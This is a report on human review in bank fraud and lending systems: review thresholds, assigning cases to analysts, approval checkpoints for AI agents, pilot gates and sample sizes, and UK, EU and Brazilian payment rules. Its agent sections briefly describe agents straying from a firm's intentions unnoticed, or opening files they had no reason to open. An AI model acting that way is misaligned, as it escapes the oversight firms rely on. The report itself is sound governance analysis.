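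Changing analysts' schedules can sometimes reduce missed alerts without adding staff. With a fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of alerts in the simulation expired before an analyst dealt with them. The share fell to 2% when Zeimarani and colleagues scheduled the same total analyst hours to match when alerts arrived. With a full team, the fixed rule did better than one that took account of the queue, but it lost that advantage when they halved the team. The simulation closely reproduces Pix's 2025 recovery rate, but it applies a single rule to every bank in the system and relies on many assumptions about fraudsters, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

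Hurried review is harder to judge because it can be the right choice. Suppose two payments each have a 7.4% chance of fraud, and passing or blocking either one costs about £37. If the analyst reviews one properly and the bank decides the other automatically, the total cost is about £48. If she reviews both in half the usual time, at £2 each, and catches only half the frauds, the total is about £45. Hurrying costs less here as long as she still catches more than about 45% of frauds and clears as many honest customers as before. A manager can't tell whether a target for cases per hour will reduce the total cost without knowing how it affects *s* and *q*.

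A bank that sends fewer alerts to analysts usually raises the score at which it creates an alert, but it should also block more payments automatically at the top of the review band. When analyst time is scarce, each review displaces another, so its cost includes the lost saving as well as the analyst's wage. If a £4 review displaces one that would have saved £8, its true cost is £12, and the band narrows from 1.4–30% to about 3.3–23%. A bank that only raises the lower limit spends scarce analyst time on payments that it could have blocked at little extra cost.

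The right limits therefore change during the day as the queue does. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a preprint on systems that can pass cases to busy experts, makes the cost of a referral depend on the current queue and includes the cost of both review and keeping cases waiting. This is more realistic than a fixed cost, but a limit that moves every hour may be hard to explain to a customer or a supervisor.

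### Choosing the reviewer as well as the case

Reviewers differ in their skills and biases. One analyst may be quick to spot forged documents, and another may wrongly reject older customers. The simplest approach, rejection learning, ignores these differences and sends a person the cases on which the model is unsure. Learning to defer uses past decisions to predict whether the model or a particular reviewer is more likely to be right about each case, and assigns the case accordingly.

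Workload limits complicate this. Suppose that Ana has a 0.95 probability of being right about case 1 and 0.90 about case 2, while Ben's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. Each has time for one case. A system that assigns the cases in order gives case 1 to Ana and case 2 to Ben, so the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.80, because Ana's advantage over Ben is 0.30 on case 2 and only 0.05 on case 1.

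Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, has published much of the work on this problem in finance. Its researchers could not find a large public record of several analysts judging the same fraud cases, so they simulated one. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) contains a million artificial bank account applications, generated from real anonymised ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Each analyst is a formula that starts from the true answer and changes it with a probability that depends on the applicant's details and the model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on the score, some use only a few details, and some are biased against applicants aged 50 or over. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take, and in some tests half the team is absent.

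With a mixed team of analysts, the simple approach did slightly better than two methods that tried to match cases to analysts. It automatically declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until they ran out of time, and accepted the rest. Its loss was about 750 on a measure that weights the two kinds of error by cost, compared with about 765 to 790 for the matching methods and 918 for the model alone. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds for the system to learn which analysts would miss one. Matching by an optimiser, which assigns a whole batch of cases at once, did better than the simple approach when all the analysts belonged to one of the three unusual groups, probably because their behaviour was easier to predict.

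Increasing the analysts' capacity from 20% of applications to 50% hardly changed the loss under the simple approach, probably because the extra applications in the review band had lower scores and contained little fraud. Human review did not make the decisions fairer either. With the model alone, the wrongful refusal rate in the group with the lower rate was 33% of the other group's. This figure was 29% or 30% with the simple approach and a mixed team, and 36% or 37% when an optimiser did the matching and analysts could take half the cases.

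*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a later and better-performing method from much the same team. It trains one model to estimate whether an application is fraudulent and a second to estimate whether a given analyst would judge it correctly. The second model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from ordinary records in which only one person decided each case. Both models give more weight to the costlier kind of error. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases at once within each analyst's workload limit.

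The test used nine simulated analysts and six scenarios, which varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two errors. Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the alternatives in five scenarios but was no better than random assignment in the sixth. In a scenario with fewer alerts and a medium cost ratio, the average cost per 100 cases was 4.58 for the model alone, 4.0 for random assignment and 3.4 for DeCCaF. Roughly half of the gain over the model alone came from using the team, and the other half came from choosing who handled each case.

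These results show that the calculations for assigning cases can work, but they provide little evidence about how real analysts would perform. The researchers built each simulated analyst to do better on average than rejecting every alert, which assumes that human review has some value. The simulated analysts also do not tire or read faster when many cases are waiting. The DeCCaF test gave the model and the nine analysts roughly a tenth of the alerts each, so it cannot show how much work a bank should automate. A bank would need its own records of real decisions and their true outcomes before it could expect a saving close to 8%.

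Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to staff. If the system gives the best analyst the hardest cases, her error rate may rise above her colleagues'. The researchers propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. The random cases would also show when an analyst's strengths have changed.

### Triggers that do not depend on a score

Banks also send some cases to a person because of simple facts about the case, whatever its score. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan suggests considering the effect on the customer, the value at risk, the uncertainty and whether the action can be reversed. Pan's example of a case that may need a person's judgement is a large transfer to a new counterparty.

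The formula already accounts for a payment's value, which largely determines *L*. With the other figures unchanged, the review band runs from about 13% to 75% for a £50 payment and from 0.14% to 4.3% for a £5,000 payment. Blocking a larger payment usually does more harm too, so the upper limit for £5,000 should probably be higher than 4.3%. A separate trigger becomes useful for very large payments. For a £250,000 payment, review is worth its cost once the chance of fraud exceeds about 1 in 35,000. Few models are accurate enough to distinguish that risk from 1 in 350,000, so it is safer to have a person review all very large payments.

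Irreversible payments increase the loss because the bank cannot recover the money. In 2025, according to Zeimarani and colleagues, Pix's recovery process returned about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. In one Brazilian case, criminals moved R$863,000 from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours, and the money left the first accounts within two to four minutes. Reviewing a payment after release is much more reasonable when the bank can still reverse it.

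An analyst reviewing a payment to a new payee can phone the customer and ask how she got the account details, which gives the analyst information the model doesn't have. This is a better reason for review than the fact that the payee is new, which most fraud models already take into account, so that reviewing every such payment may count the same warning twice. But new payees are common. If 5% of a million payments go to one, reviewing them all at five minutes each takes over 4,000 hours, so a bank will usually want to combine this trigger with another, such as the payment amount.

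Both errors tend to be worse for a vulnerable customer, such as someone with dementia or someone whose relative controls their money. The customer may be unable to absorb a loss, and a blocked payment may be their rent. If *L* and *F* both double, the most that a review can be worth also doubles. This justifies a longer conversation with better-trained staff, rather than only the ordinary queue. The bank can use this trigger only when it knows about the vulnerability, which it often doesn't.

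When a customer's data is incomplete, a model may fill the gap with an average value and produce a normal-looking score that nobody has calibrated for such customers. The case should go to someone who can obtain the missing information, because an analyst with the same incomplete data will do little better than the model.

Criminals can learn any fixed trigger and avoid it. Brazilian rules cap Pix transfers from personal accounts at R$1,000 between 8 pm and 6 am unless the customer has raised the limit. The *PixSim* simulation assumes that thieves who take over an account stay within this limit. A bank can make evasion harder by adding up payments over a day or a week and reviewing a random sample of those below the limit.

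### Approving what an agent does

AI agents complicate the choice because they take many steps before they reach a decision. If an agent takes ten steps, each 98% reliable and independent of the others, it gets all ten right 82% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because one badly scanned document can cause errors in three of them, and a later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake. Still, a ten-step system that its supplier describes as 98% reliable per step may go wrong in nearly one run in five.

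Approving only the final result is a poor way to find these errors. Suppose an agent handling a loan application reads a couple's joint income as one person's at step two, then uses that figure correctly in the eight remaining steps. The loan officer sees a summary with an income of £62,000, repayments that fit the income and a recommendation to approve. Nothing looks wrong, and she would have to open the original payslips to find the mistake. Final approval also comes too late to prevent anything the agent has already done, such as sending the customer a letter or freezing an account.

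Asking a person to approve all ten steps would mean ten reviews per application and would surely encourage rubber-stamping. A firm can instead have people review the steps that are hard to undo or that much of the later work depends on, and use automatic checks elsewhere. If such checks caught and corrected half the errors at each step, reliability per step would rise to 99%, and the whole run would succeed about 90% of the time.

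Regulators have been moving towards human approval of particular actions. In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board proposed limiting what agents may do and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain amounts, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Board also warned that an agent could stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly. CNA reports that the final version includes the call for risk-based approval triggers, and that the Board strengthened its recommendations on agents partly because of comments on the draft and growing interest among financial firms.

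A firm that takes a risk-based approach still has to decide what triggers human review. A limit on each payment is easy to write into software, but an agent that may spend up to £1,000 without approval can make fifty payments of £900, so the triggers should cover totals as well as single actions. They should also cover actions that move no money, such as changing a customer's address, which may be the first step in a fraud. A new tool can change what an agent does, so adding one is a good reason to recheck the triggers.

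Singapore's framework for AI agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), gives more detail on how this might work. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published it in July 2026 with financial institutions and technology firms (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). According to Fintech News Singapore, it is for agents that take actions such as starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

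SAFR's premise is that such agents often work too fast for people to intervene. According to Charltons Quantum, the framework therefore places "governance checkpoints" between an agent proposing an action and carrying it out. These verify and record the proposed action, and keep the agent within its mandate and the firm's policies and risk limits. Unlike the review checkpoints discussed so far, they need not involve a person. A bank's software might approve a £40 refund within the agent's mandate, refuse a payment to a sanctioned country and hold a £4,000 refund for an employee to review.

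This division of work seems sensible because software can check every action against a written limit and people cannot. It helps less with an action that is within the limits but still mistaken, like the loan based on the wrong income. SAFR is also only a proposal, not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Banks may also find it hard to keep an agent's mandate up to date. When Pan asked a senior leader at a global bank whether a mandate could change in real time as conditions changed, the leader said the question was difficult and needed more analysis.

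### What oversight costs

Pan's figure for the cost of human oversight, 70 to 75% of an AI customer-service agent's variable running costs, comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. Processing text with the AI model "frequently" accounts for another 20 to 25%. McKinsey presents these figures as its own analysis, but it names no bank, gives no sample size and does not explain how it measured people's time. It also advises companies on introducing agents. The oversight figure is best treated as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of agent.

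Even if the 72% figure is right, a high share does not mean that oversight is expensive. Suppose that people review 15% of an agent's runs at £4 each, an average of 60p across all runs. If that is 72% of the variable cost, the total is about 83p per run. If the price of running the model then halves, oversight's share rises even though the bank reviews no more runs. The share also leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance.

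McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of agents' runs in customer onboarding. In its example, opening a bank account takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of people to oversee them, yet it estimates that the full cost per customer can fall from about $50–150 to about $10–30. These figures are illustrative and based on what McKinsey calls standard benchmarks, but if they are roughly right, a bank could afford considerably more review and still save money.

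McKinsey recommends redesigning work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. That is good advice when exceptions come from badly designed forms or missing documents. But when they come from real doubt about a customer or a payment, a bank that removes the review saves the review cost *c* and pays for the errors the reviewer would have caught.

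## Running the pilot, from silent testing to full release

After a bank decides which cases people should review, it still has to find out whether the system and the reviewers perform as it expects. A careful pilot can do this in five stages. The bank tests the system on past data, runs it silently on live cases, lets it advise staff, lets it act alone on a few low-risk cases while people check every decision, and then releases it more widely while people check a sample of decisions.

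There is no standard sequence of pilot stages. The Financial Stability Board lists seven phases in the life of an AI system, from inception to retirement, but only as an illustration. It also observes that firms often start with non-critical operations and move on to critical ones "as they gain comfort with use". Comfort is a risky basis for that decision, because people become comfortable when they see nothing go wrong, and that may be only because nobody has looked. A gate bases the decision on written conditions instead.

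### Setting the gate

The Financial Stability Board prefers firms to set performance thresholds before a system produces any output, rather than decide what counts as adequate after seeing it. The thresholds should mark which results are acceptable, which need investigation and which point to a significant problem. Setting them early makes it harder to mistake luck for improvement. If a bank measures twelve unrelated things and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is a 46% chance that at least one will, and a team that has spent a year on the project will probably find it.

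Firms find it hard to choose the thresholds. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that respondents asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or a system needs 95%. Accuracy alone can't settle this. Take 1,000 alerts that include 100 frauds, at the earlier costs of £500 for a missed fraud and £40 for a wrongful block. A system that is 95% accurate but whose 50 errors are all missed frauds costs £25,000. One that is 90% accurate, with 10 missed frauds and 90 wrongful blocks, costs £8,600. The gate should therefore limit each kind of error separately.

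Respondents also asked whether a system is ready once it does as well as a person, or whether it has to do much better. Equal performance seems a reasonable minimum, but software can repeat one mistake on thousands of customers before anyone notices, so a bank may want the system to do better than that. Demanding perfection makes little sense. One firm told the FCA that people expect an AI system to be nearly perfect even when it already does better than a human reasonably could. The fair comparison is with the bank's existing process, so the bank has to measure that process's errors too.

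Here is what the gates might contain for a bank introducing a new model that can freeze suspicious payments. The numbers are illustrative.

| To move from | The bank needs | It stops or goes back if |
|---|---|---|
| Past data to shadow mode | A lower total cost of errors than the current model over the latest three months, with no main customer group worse off | The model relies on information that arrives only after the payment |
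| Shadow mode to advice | Six weeks of live scores, with at most 0.1% of payments unscored | Alerts would exceed the analysts' available hours |
| Advice to limited automatic action | Fewer wrong decisions with the advice than without it, on randomly assigned cases | Analysts miss more frauds when they see the advice |
| Limited automatic action to wider release | No wrongful freeze in 5,000 payments | Staff fail to switch the system off in a drill |
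| Wider release to full release | Both error rates within their limits at 5%, 25% and 50% of customers | Either rate exceeds its limit for two weeks |

Each gate also needs a named person to make the decision by the deadline. For results that cause mild concern, the Financial Stability Board suggests further testing and closer monitoring. The bank should set a limit on extensions in advance, because a pilot that keeps being extended until it passes will eventually pass by luck.

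The Board accepts that thresholds may be harder to set in advance for AI agents, whose actions matter as well as their results. An agent might reach the right decision on a loan after reading files it had no reason to open. A bank can still set limits on particular actions, such as no payments outside the agent's mandate.

### Tests on past data

Testing the system on past data can reveal failures without harming customers. The bank might train the model on cases from January to September and test it on cases from October to December. A random split would make the test easier, because the model could learn from a December fraud before being tested on one from November. The test can show how well the model ranks cases, how it treats different groups of customers and how it handles extreme inputs. It can also expose overfitting, where a model does well on the data it learned from but badly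 on new data.

Staff should check when each field in the data gets its value. A field such as "account restricted" may predict fraud almost perfectly because an analyst fills it in after confirming the fraud. The model will then look excellent in the test but lose most of its ability to detect fraud on live payments.

The Financial Stability Board reports that one large international bank stopped at this stage. The bank was developing a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform its existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better, including on stability (how reliable its outputs are over time). The training data did not represent the data the model would receive in use, and other aspects of the model did not fully match deployment conditions. The new model was also more complex and therefore harder to assess. The bank postponed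 deployment and kept the old model.

The Board does not name the bank or give any figures, so readers cannot tell how close the decision was. But other firms could do as the bank did and compare a new model with the simpler one already in use, looking at more than average performance.

Past data cannot show whether the live data feed works, how customers and staff will react, or what would have happened to the payments the old system blocked.

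### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system scores live cases but nobody acts on its output. This is a good way to find practical faults. For example, the customer's device data may arrive four seconds after the bank has to decide, the model may be unable to score a new type of account, or it may raise twice as many alerts as the analysts can handle. Respondents to the FCA warned that a model can behave very differently in practice than in earlier tests, and shadow mode can reveal some of the difference before it affects anyone. The bank should save each score as the system produces it, so that nobody can recalculate it later with better data.

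Shadow mode cannot show how people would react to the system's decisions, because those decisions are not carried out. If the system had frozen a payment, the customer might have rung the bank, and a thief might have tried again with a smaller amount.

AI agents are especially hard to test silently because their later steps depend on replies to their earlier ones. An agent handling a loan application might need to ask for a missing payslip. In a silent test nobody sends the request, so either the test of that application ends there or someone has to make up a reply.

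### Advice to staff

Once analysts can see the system's recommendations, the bank is testing the analysts and the system together. The bank can show recommendations on a randomly chosen half of the alerts, then compare errors and handling time with the other half. If analysts chose when to use the recommendations instead, they might consult them mainly on hard cases, which would make the system look worse than it is.

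The comparison should use errors rather than how often analysts agree with the system, because analysts who accept 97% of recommendations may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking. The bank can ask analysts to record their own decision on some cases before they see the recommendation, then count how often they switch to the right answer and how often to the wrong one.

An analyst who learns a new warning sign from the advice will also look for it in cases without advice, which makes the advice look less useful than it is. Giving the advice to some whole teams and not others reduces this problem, but the bank then needs several teams in each group, since one team may already be better than another.

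Results from this stage can make the system look better than it is, because analysts correct some of its errors before they reach a customer. The bank should therefore keep the system's original recommendation as well as the final decision, so it can see what the system would have done alone.

### Automatic action, first on a few cases and then on many

At the next stage the system freezes or releases payments itself, and people check all of its decisions soon afterwards. The bank might begin with payments under £200 from 1% of customers. The risk depends on what the system can do as well as on its task. The Financial Stability Board points out that an agent with an unimportant task can still cause significant harm if it has access to sensitive data or computer systems.

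Full review has to include the payments the system released, because any missed frauds are among them. Reviewing 5,000 payments at five minutes each takes about 417 hours, which is a good reason to keep this stage small. The bank learns how real customers respond to a freeze and whether staff can reverse one quickly, but it learns little about large payments because this stage excludes them.

In wider release, the bank adds customers in steps and analysts review a random sample of decisions. Shortages of staff or computing capacity may appear only at this stage, as they did at TSB. Rare errors may also appear only then, although a sample can easily miss them. If a fault affects 50 customers and analysts review 2% of decisions at random, they have a 36% chance of seeing none of the 50. The bank can reduce this risk by reviewing more decisions about new products and small groups of customers.

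The bank should also leave a random group of customers on the old process for as long as it reasonably can. Without this group, it cannot tell whether fraud fell because of the new system or because of something else, such as the police arresting a gang. The bank also has to keep the old process working in case it needs to return to it. How far to relax review after full release is a separate decision that depends on what the reviewers add.

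### How many cases a pilot needs

A pilot without errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate of wrongful freezes is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* payments is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So a bank that sees no wrongful freeze in 5,000 payments can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.06%, or 600 per million. If it handles a million payments a month, it could pass this gate and still freeze 600 honest customers each month. Supporting a limit of 10 per million would take about 300,000 payments without a wrongful freeze.

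The calculation assumes that the bank would notice every wrongful freeze. If it notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.12%. The calculation also treats payments as independent, but payments from the same customer tend to go wrong together, so 5,000 payments from 500 people contain less information than 5,000 payments from 5,000 people.

Showing an improvement usually takes more cases than this. For two groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

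7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). Showing a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1.5% takes about 11,000 cases in each group. A fall to 1% takes about 2,300, and a fall to 1.8% takes about 73,000.

With just 1,000 cases in each group, a fall from 2% to 1.5% would mean about 20 errors in one group and 15 in the other. A manager could accurately report 25% fewer errors, but two groups with the same true error rate would differ by at least five errors nearly half the time. The result would therefore be almost no evidence that the new system was better.

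Shadow mode can need far fewer cases because both systems assess the same payments, so only the payments that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the new system corrects the old one's mistakes on 0.8% of payments and makes new mistakes on 0.3%, its error rate is again half a percentage point lower, but about 3,500 payments are enough to detect the difference. The saving disappears if the two systems make unrelated mistakes. The bank also has to know the true outcome of the payments on which the systems disagree, which is often the difficult part.

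Missed frauds are the hardest thing to measure because fraud is rare. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a pilot of 10,000 payments contains about ten frauds. If the system catches nine of the ten, its true catch rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Estimating a catch rate of around 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 frauds, or about 140,000 payments. A small pilot is a much better test of how the system treats honest customers than of how much fraud it stops.

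The bank should choose the number of cases before the pilot starts and should not stop early because the results look good. If it tests the results five times during the pilot and stops at the first statistically significant difference, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The gate should still allow the bank to stop early if customers are being harmed.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

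Even a large pilot can lead to the wrong conclusion if the bank cannot see how its decisions turned out. When the system blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. When the system refuses a loan, there is no repayment or default to observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision affects which true outcomes, or labels, the bank can observe.

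This also affects tests on past data. If a lender's old model always refused people with short credit histories, the lender has no repayment records for them. A new model that would approve many of them may be much better or much worse, and the lender cannot tell which from the old records. A new model can look good on those records merely by making the same decisions as the old one.

The most direct remedy is to let a small random share of cases through. For example, a bank might randomly release 100 of the 2,000 payments its system would have blocked. If 70 prove fraudulent and 30 legitimate, about 30% of the blocks would have been wrong, give or take nine percentage points. At £500 each, the 70 frauds would cost the bank £35,000. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many releases.

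The bank should bear this loss, but a refund doesn't undo the customer's distress, and the stolen money still goes to criminals. The bank can reduce the harm by releasing only small payments, though it then learns only about small payments. It can also release a larger share of the payments it is unsure about, perhaps one in ten near the blocking threshold and one in a hundred at the highest scores. To get a fair overall estimate, it then counts each released payment near the threshold as 10 payments and each one at the highest scores as 100.

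For loans, random releases mean approving some applicants whom the model would refuse. Those who repay benefit from the loan, but those who default may end up with debts and a damaged credit record, which harms them more than the lost money harms the lender. The most defensible version is to make small loans to applicants just below the cut-off. These loans reveal little about applicants far below it, but the lender is unlikely to want to lend to those people.

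Independent investigation is cheaper for payments. An analyst who has not seen the score takes a random sample of blocked payments, calls the customers and decides which payments were genuine. Nobody has to lose money, but the analyst can be wrong, especially when a fraudster has coached the customer to insist that the payment is genuine. If 30% of the blocks are mistakes and the analyst misjudges one in ten of both the genuine and the fraudulent payments, she will report that 34% are mistakes. Counting complaints is even cheaper, but gives only a rough minimum for the number of mistaken blocks.

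Some outcomes appear only after a delay. A customer may not notice a fraudulent payment until her next statement, and a borrower may take a year to default. If 70% of past frauds were reported within four weeks, a pilot with 21 reports after four weeks probably had about 30 frauds. The bank can wait for the remaining reports, but its evidence gets older in the meantime, and Deng's method would then require more evidence.

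When outcomes are scarce, the Financial Stability Board suggests comparing a system's output with that of another model, preferably one that uses different data or methods. The comparison can identify cases worth investigating, but it cannot show which model is right, and both may be wrong about the same customers.

### Why good pilots disappoint later

A common reason for a higher error rate after full release is that the pilot contained easier cases. Suppose a claims system makes errors on 0.5% of simple claims and 4% of complicated ones. In a pilot with 95% simple claims, its error rate is about 0.7%. If only 70% of all the insurer's claims are simple, the rate after full release will be about 1.6%, even though the system has not changed. The insurer can predict this by measuring the error rate for each type of claim separately and weighting it by that type's share of all claims. The pilot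 needs enough complicated claims to estimate their error rate.

The staff may be unusual too. Managers tend to choose volunteers or their best analysts for a pilot, give them fewer cases and keep an engineer nearby. People also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Choosing staff at random and giving them normal workloads for at least the last few weeks would make the results more realistic.

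Short pilots miss seasonal and economic changes. A six-week pilot in spring will not include Christmas shopping, and a pilot run during a year of steady employment will not show how a credit model behaves in a recession. During a longer pilot, the system itself may change. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers continuously update some large models without users being able to see the changes. If a bank receives a new version halfway through, it tests each version for only half the pilot, so the gate should specify which changes send the system back a stage.

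A less obvious source of error is that fraudsters respond to the system. They have little reason to study a control that covers 1% of customers but good reason to study one that covers everyone, so catch rates may fall after full release.

Criminals can also distort the comparison by moving to unprotected customers. Suppose a bank protects half its customers with a new system, and each half would otherwise suffer 100 frauds. If thieves shift 20 of those frauds to the unprotected half, the bank counts 80 frauds among protected customers and 120 among the others. Fraud appears to have fallen by one-third, but the total is still 200. To detect this, the bank has to look at total fraud as well as the difference between the groups.

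### The FCA's AI Live Testing

Supervisors have started to help firms move from test data to real customers. To join AI Live Testing, the FCA programme described earlier, a firm must have done some testing, plan to deploy within a few months and be able to show how it would test the system live against clearly defined risks. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, published in January 2026, set out these conditions and what happens in each phase.

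In the discovery phase, the firm discusses the system's purpose, design, oversight and main risks with the FCA and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. During framework validation, they examine whether the firm's planned tests, guardrails and monitoring address those risks. The firm then runs the system with real customers, monitors it against the risks and measures from the validation phase, and evaluates the results with the FCA. This order makes sense because the firm must say what it will measure before it sees live results.

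The programme does not certify systems. The FCA can give a firm individual guidance or modify a requirement where appropriate, and it can end a firm's participation at any time. *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) listed basic questions that the FCA hoped to explore, such as how to judge whether a model is robust enough and what to do if nobody can explain its output. Firms should therefore not expect the FCA to have a pass mark ready.

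The first cohort joined in October 2025 and consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Financial Reporter's *FCA's AI testing scheme to focus on financial advice* describes uses such as resolving debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints. The FCA (2026) then chose eight firms for the second cohort: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), Palindrome and UBS. Their projects include payments by AI agents, money laundering detection and customer identity checks, which are closer to the decisions discussed here.

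The second cohort started testing in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, slightly later than it first intended. The evaluation will assess whether the programme met its objectives, so it may contain few error rates for individual systems. The FCA also looked for mature and innovative projects when selecting participants, so ordinary firms may do less well.

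Another limitation is that each cohort has only about six months of live testing. The FCA says each test's length depends on when there is enough monitoring data, but it also requires all tests to end in time for the evaluation. Six months may be plenty for a system that handles complaints, but it is too short to learn whether a lending model chose borrowers who will repay.

### What supervisors have published so far

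The FCA's promised report on good and poor practice came out on 19 October 2026. It draws partly on AI Live Testing and contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The report creates no new requirements and leaves each firm to decide what is proportionate.

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes a firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints and, before release, tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms it describes assumed that their AI's output was clear without testing whether different groups understood it. Some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, and some accepted suppliers' assurances without checking them. One firm had to redesign its product when the supplier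 retired the underlying model.

Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that the report also criticises firms that relied too heavily on language models to spot signs of vulnerability without proper testing. The Paypers notes that the report criticises firms that did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. These warnings are useful for designing a gate, but a firm still has to work out its own error limits and sample sizes.

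Hong Kong's central bank, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, runs a comparable scheme for generative AI. Its GenAI Sandbox has given banks supervisory guidance, technical support and computing power. The Financial Stability Board calls it a success and notes that it has expanded to securities, asset management, insurance, pensions and stored-value payment services. This growth shows that firms want the help, but not that their systems made fewer mistakes with customers. In Singapore, the handbook and the proposed framework for agents described earlier offer methods for controlling AI rather than results from live trials.

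Incident reports may provide better evidence on rare failures. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A fault that occurs once in a million payments will probably not appear in any one firm's pilot, but it could appear several times a year across fifty firms. Near-misses are usually more common than failures. Whether reporting helps will depend on firms recognising near-misses and on the FCA sharing what it learns.

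## Human review in payment and card fraud detection

Once a fraud system has passed its pilot, it has to keep up with ordinary payments, which often move too fast for a person to be involved. A UK bank may have several days to investigate a suspicious transfer, but a card issuer has less than a second to approve a purchase. When staff don't have time to review the payment itself, they can only review the rules that stopped it, a sample of past decisions, or the customer's complaint.

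### From score to decision

The £1,800 payment discussed earlier was slow enough for a person to review. When the bank's software scores a new payment, it can look at the age of the payee's account details and any recent change to the customer's password or address, as well as her past payments. The software also applies fixed rules, such as "hold any first payment over £1,000 made within a day of a password change". A rule can hold a payment that scored too low for the review band.

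The customer is usually the first person to check a held payment, after getting an automatic message asking whether they made it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia processes more than 20 million payments a day and sends customers more than 40,000 warnings through its app, about one for every 500 payments (CommBank, 2026). If analysts spent five minutes on each warning, the bank would need nearly 500 of them working full time every day.

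Messages that ask customers to confirm a payment work well when a thief has stolen a card, because the real owner knows she didn't make the purchase. But if a fraudster has persuaded the customer to make the payment herself, she will truthfully confirm it. And if a thief has taken over the account and changed the phone number, the message goes to the thief, so an analyst should call a number the bank held before any recent change.

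An analyst reviewing an alert can see the payment, the reasons for the alert, the customer's history and any earlier alerts, and may also see links to other accounts. The Financial Stability Board describes a digital bank whose system looks for suspicious backgrounds in customers' facial-recognition images, to find people who control accounts used for moving stolen money. Two honest flatmates might well photograph themselves against the same wall, so someone needs to check a matching background before the bank acts on it.

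When the analyst calls the customer, she can ask whether anyone told them what to say to the bank. She can also ask the payee's bank about the receiving account, which may be new and already have taken money from several strangers. She can release the payment, refuse it, hold it while she waits for an answer, or restrict the customer's account if she thinks a thief is using it. She usually can't change the model or its thresholds.

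Her decision goes back to the bank's data scientists, who use it to retrain the model. They also need to know why the payment did not go through. A customer who gives up and cancels a payment after an hour on hold has not confirmed fraud, but a system that records every cancelled payment as fraud will learn to stop more payments like that one.

### How much time there is

| Payment | Time available | What a person can do |
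|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | A fraction of a second to approve or decline | Review a decline or disputed charge afterwards |
| EU instant payment | Ten seconds for the money to arrive | Review a refusal or a reported fraud afterwards |
| Suspicious payment in Brazil's Pix | Up to 30 minutes by day, or 60 at night | Make a quick check before release |
| UK bank transfer | Until the end of the next business day, or the fourth if the bank has grounds to suspect fraud | Question the customer and contact the other bank |

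Card issuers can partly get around their time limit by declining a purchase, texting the customer and letting her try again if she confirms it. This works something like a hold, though it causes some embarrassment at the till. It doesn't help much with automatic payments, such as insurance premiums, because nobody is there to try again.

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 moves some checks outside the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment. Before a customer authorises a transfer, her bank must check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn her if it doesn't. Banks also screen their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of during each instant payment, so staff can investigate a possible match without holding up a particular transfer.

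UK law gives analysts much more time for some payments. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion*, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 normally require money to reach the payee's account by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receipt if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If the bank receives the £1,800 order on a Friday, it normally has until Monday night, but with such grounds it can hold the money until Thursday night.

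A high score alone may not justify the longer delay. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires an objective factual basis for the suspicion, and treats an unusual payment only as a reason to start asking questions. The bank must also establish its grounds by the normal deadline, Monday night in this example. It can then use the extra days to contact the customer or others, such as the police, but only for as long as that takes. It cannot extend the delay just because its analysts have a backlog.

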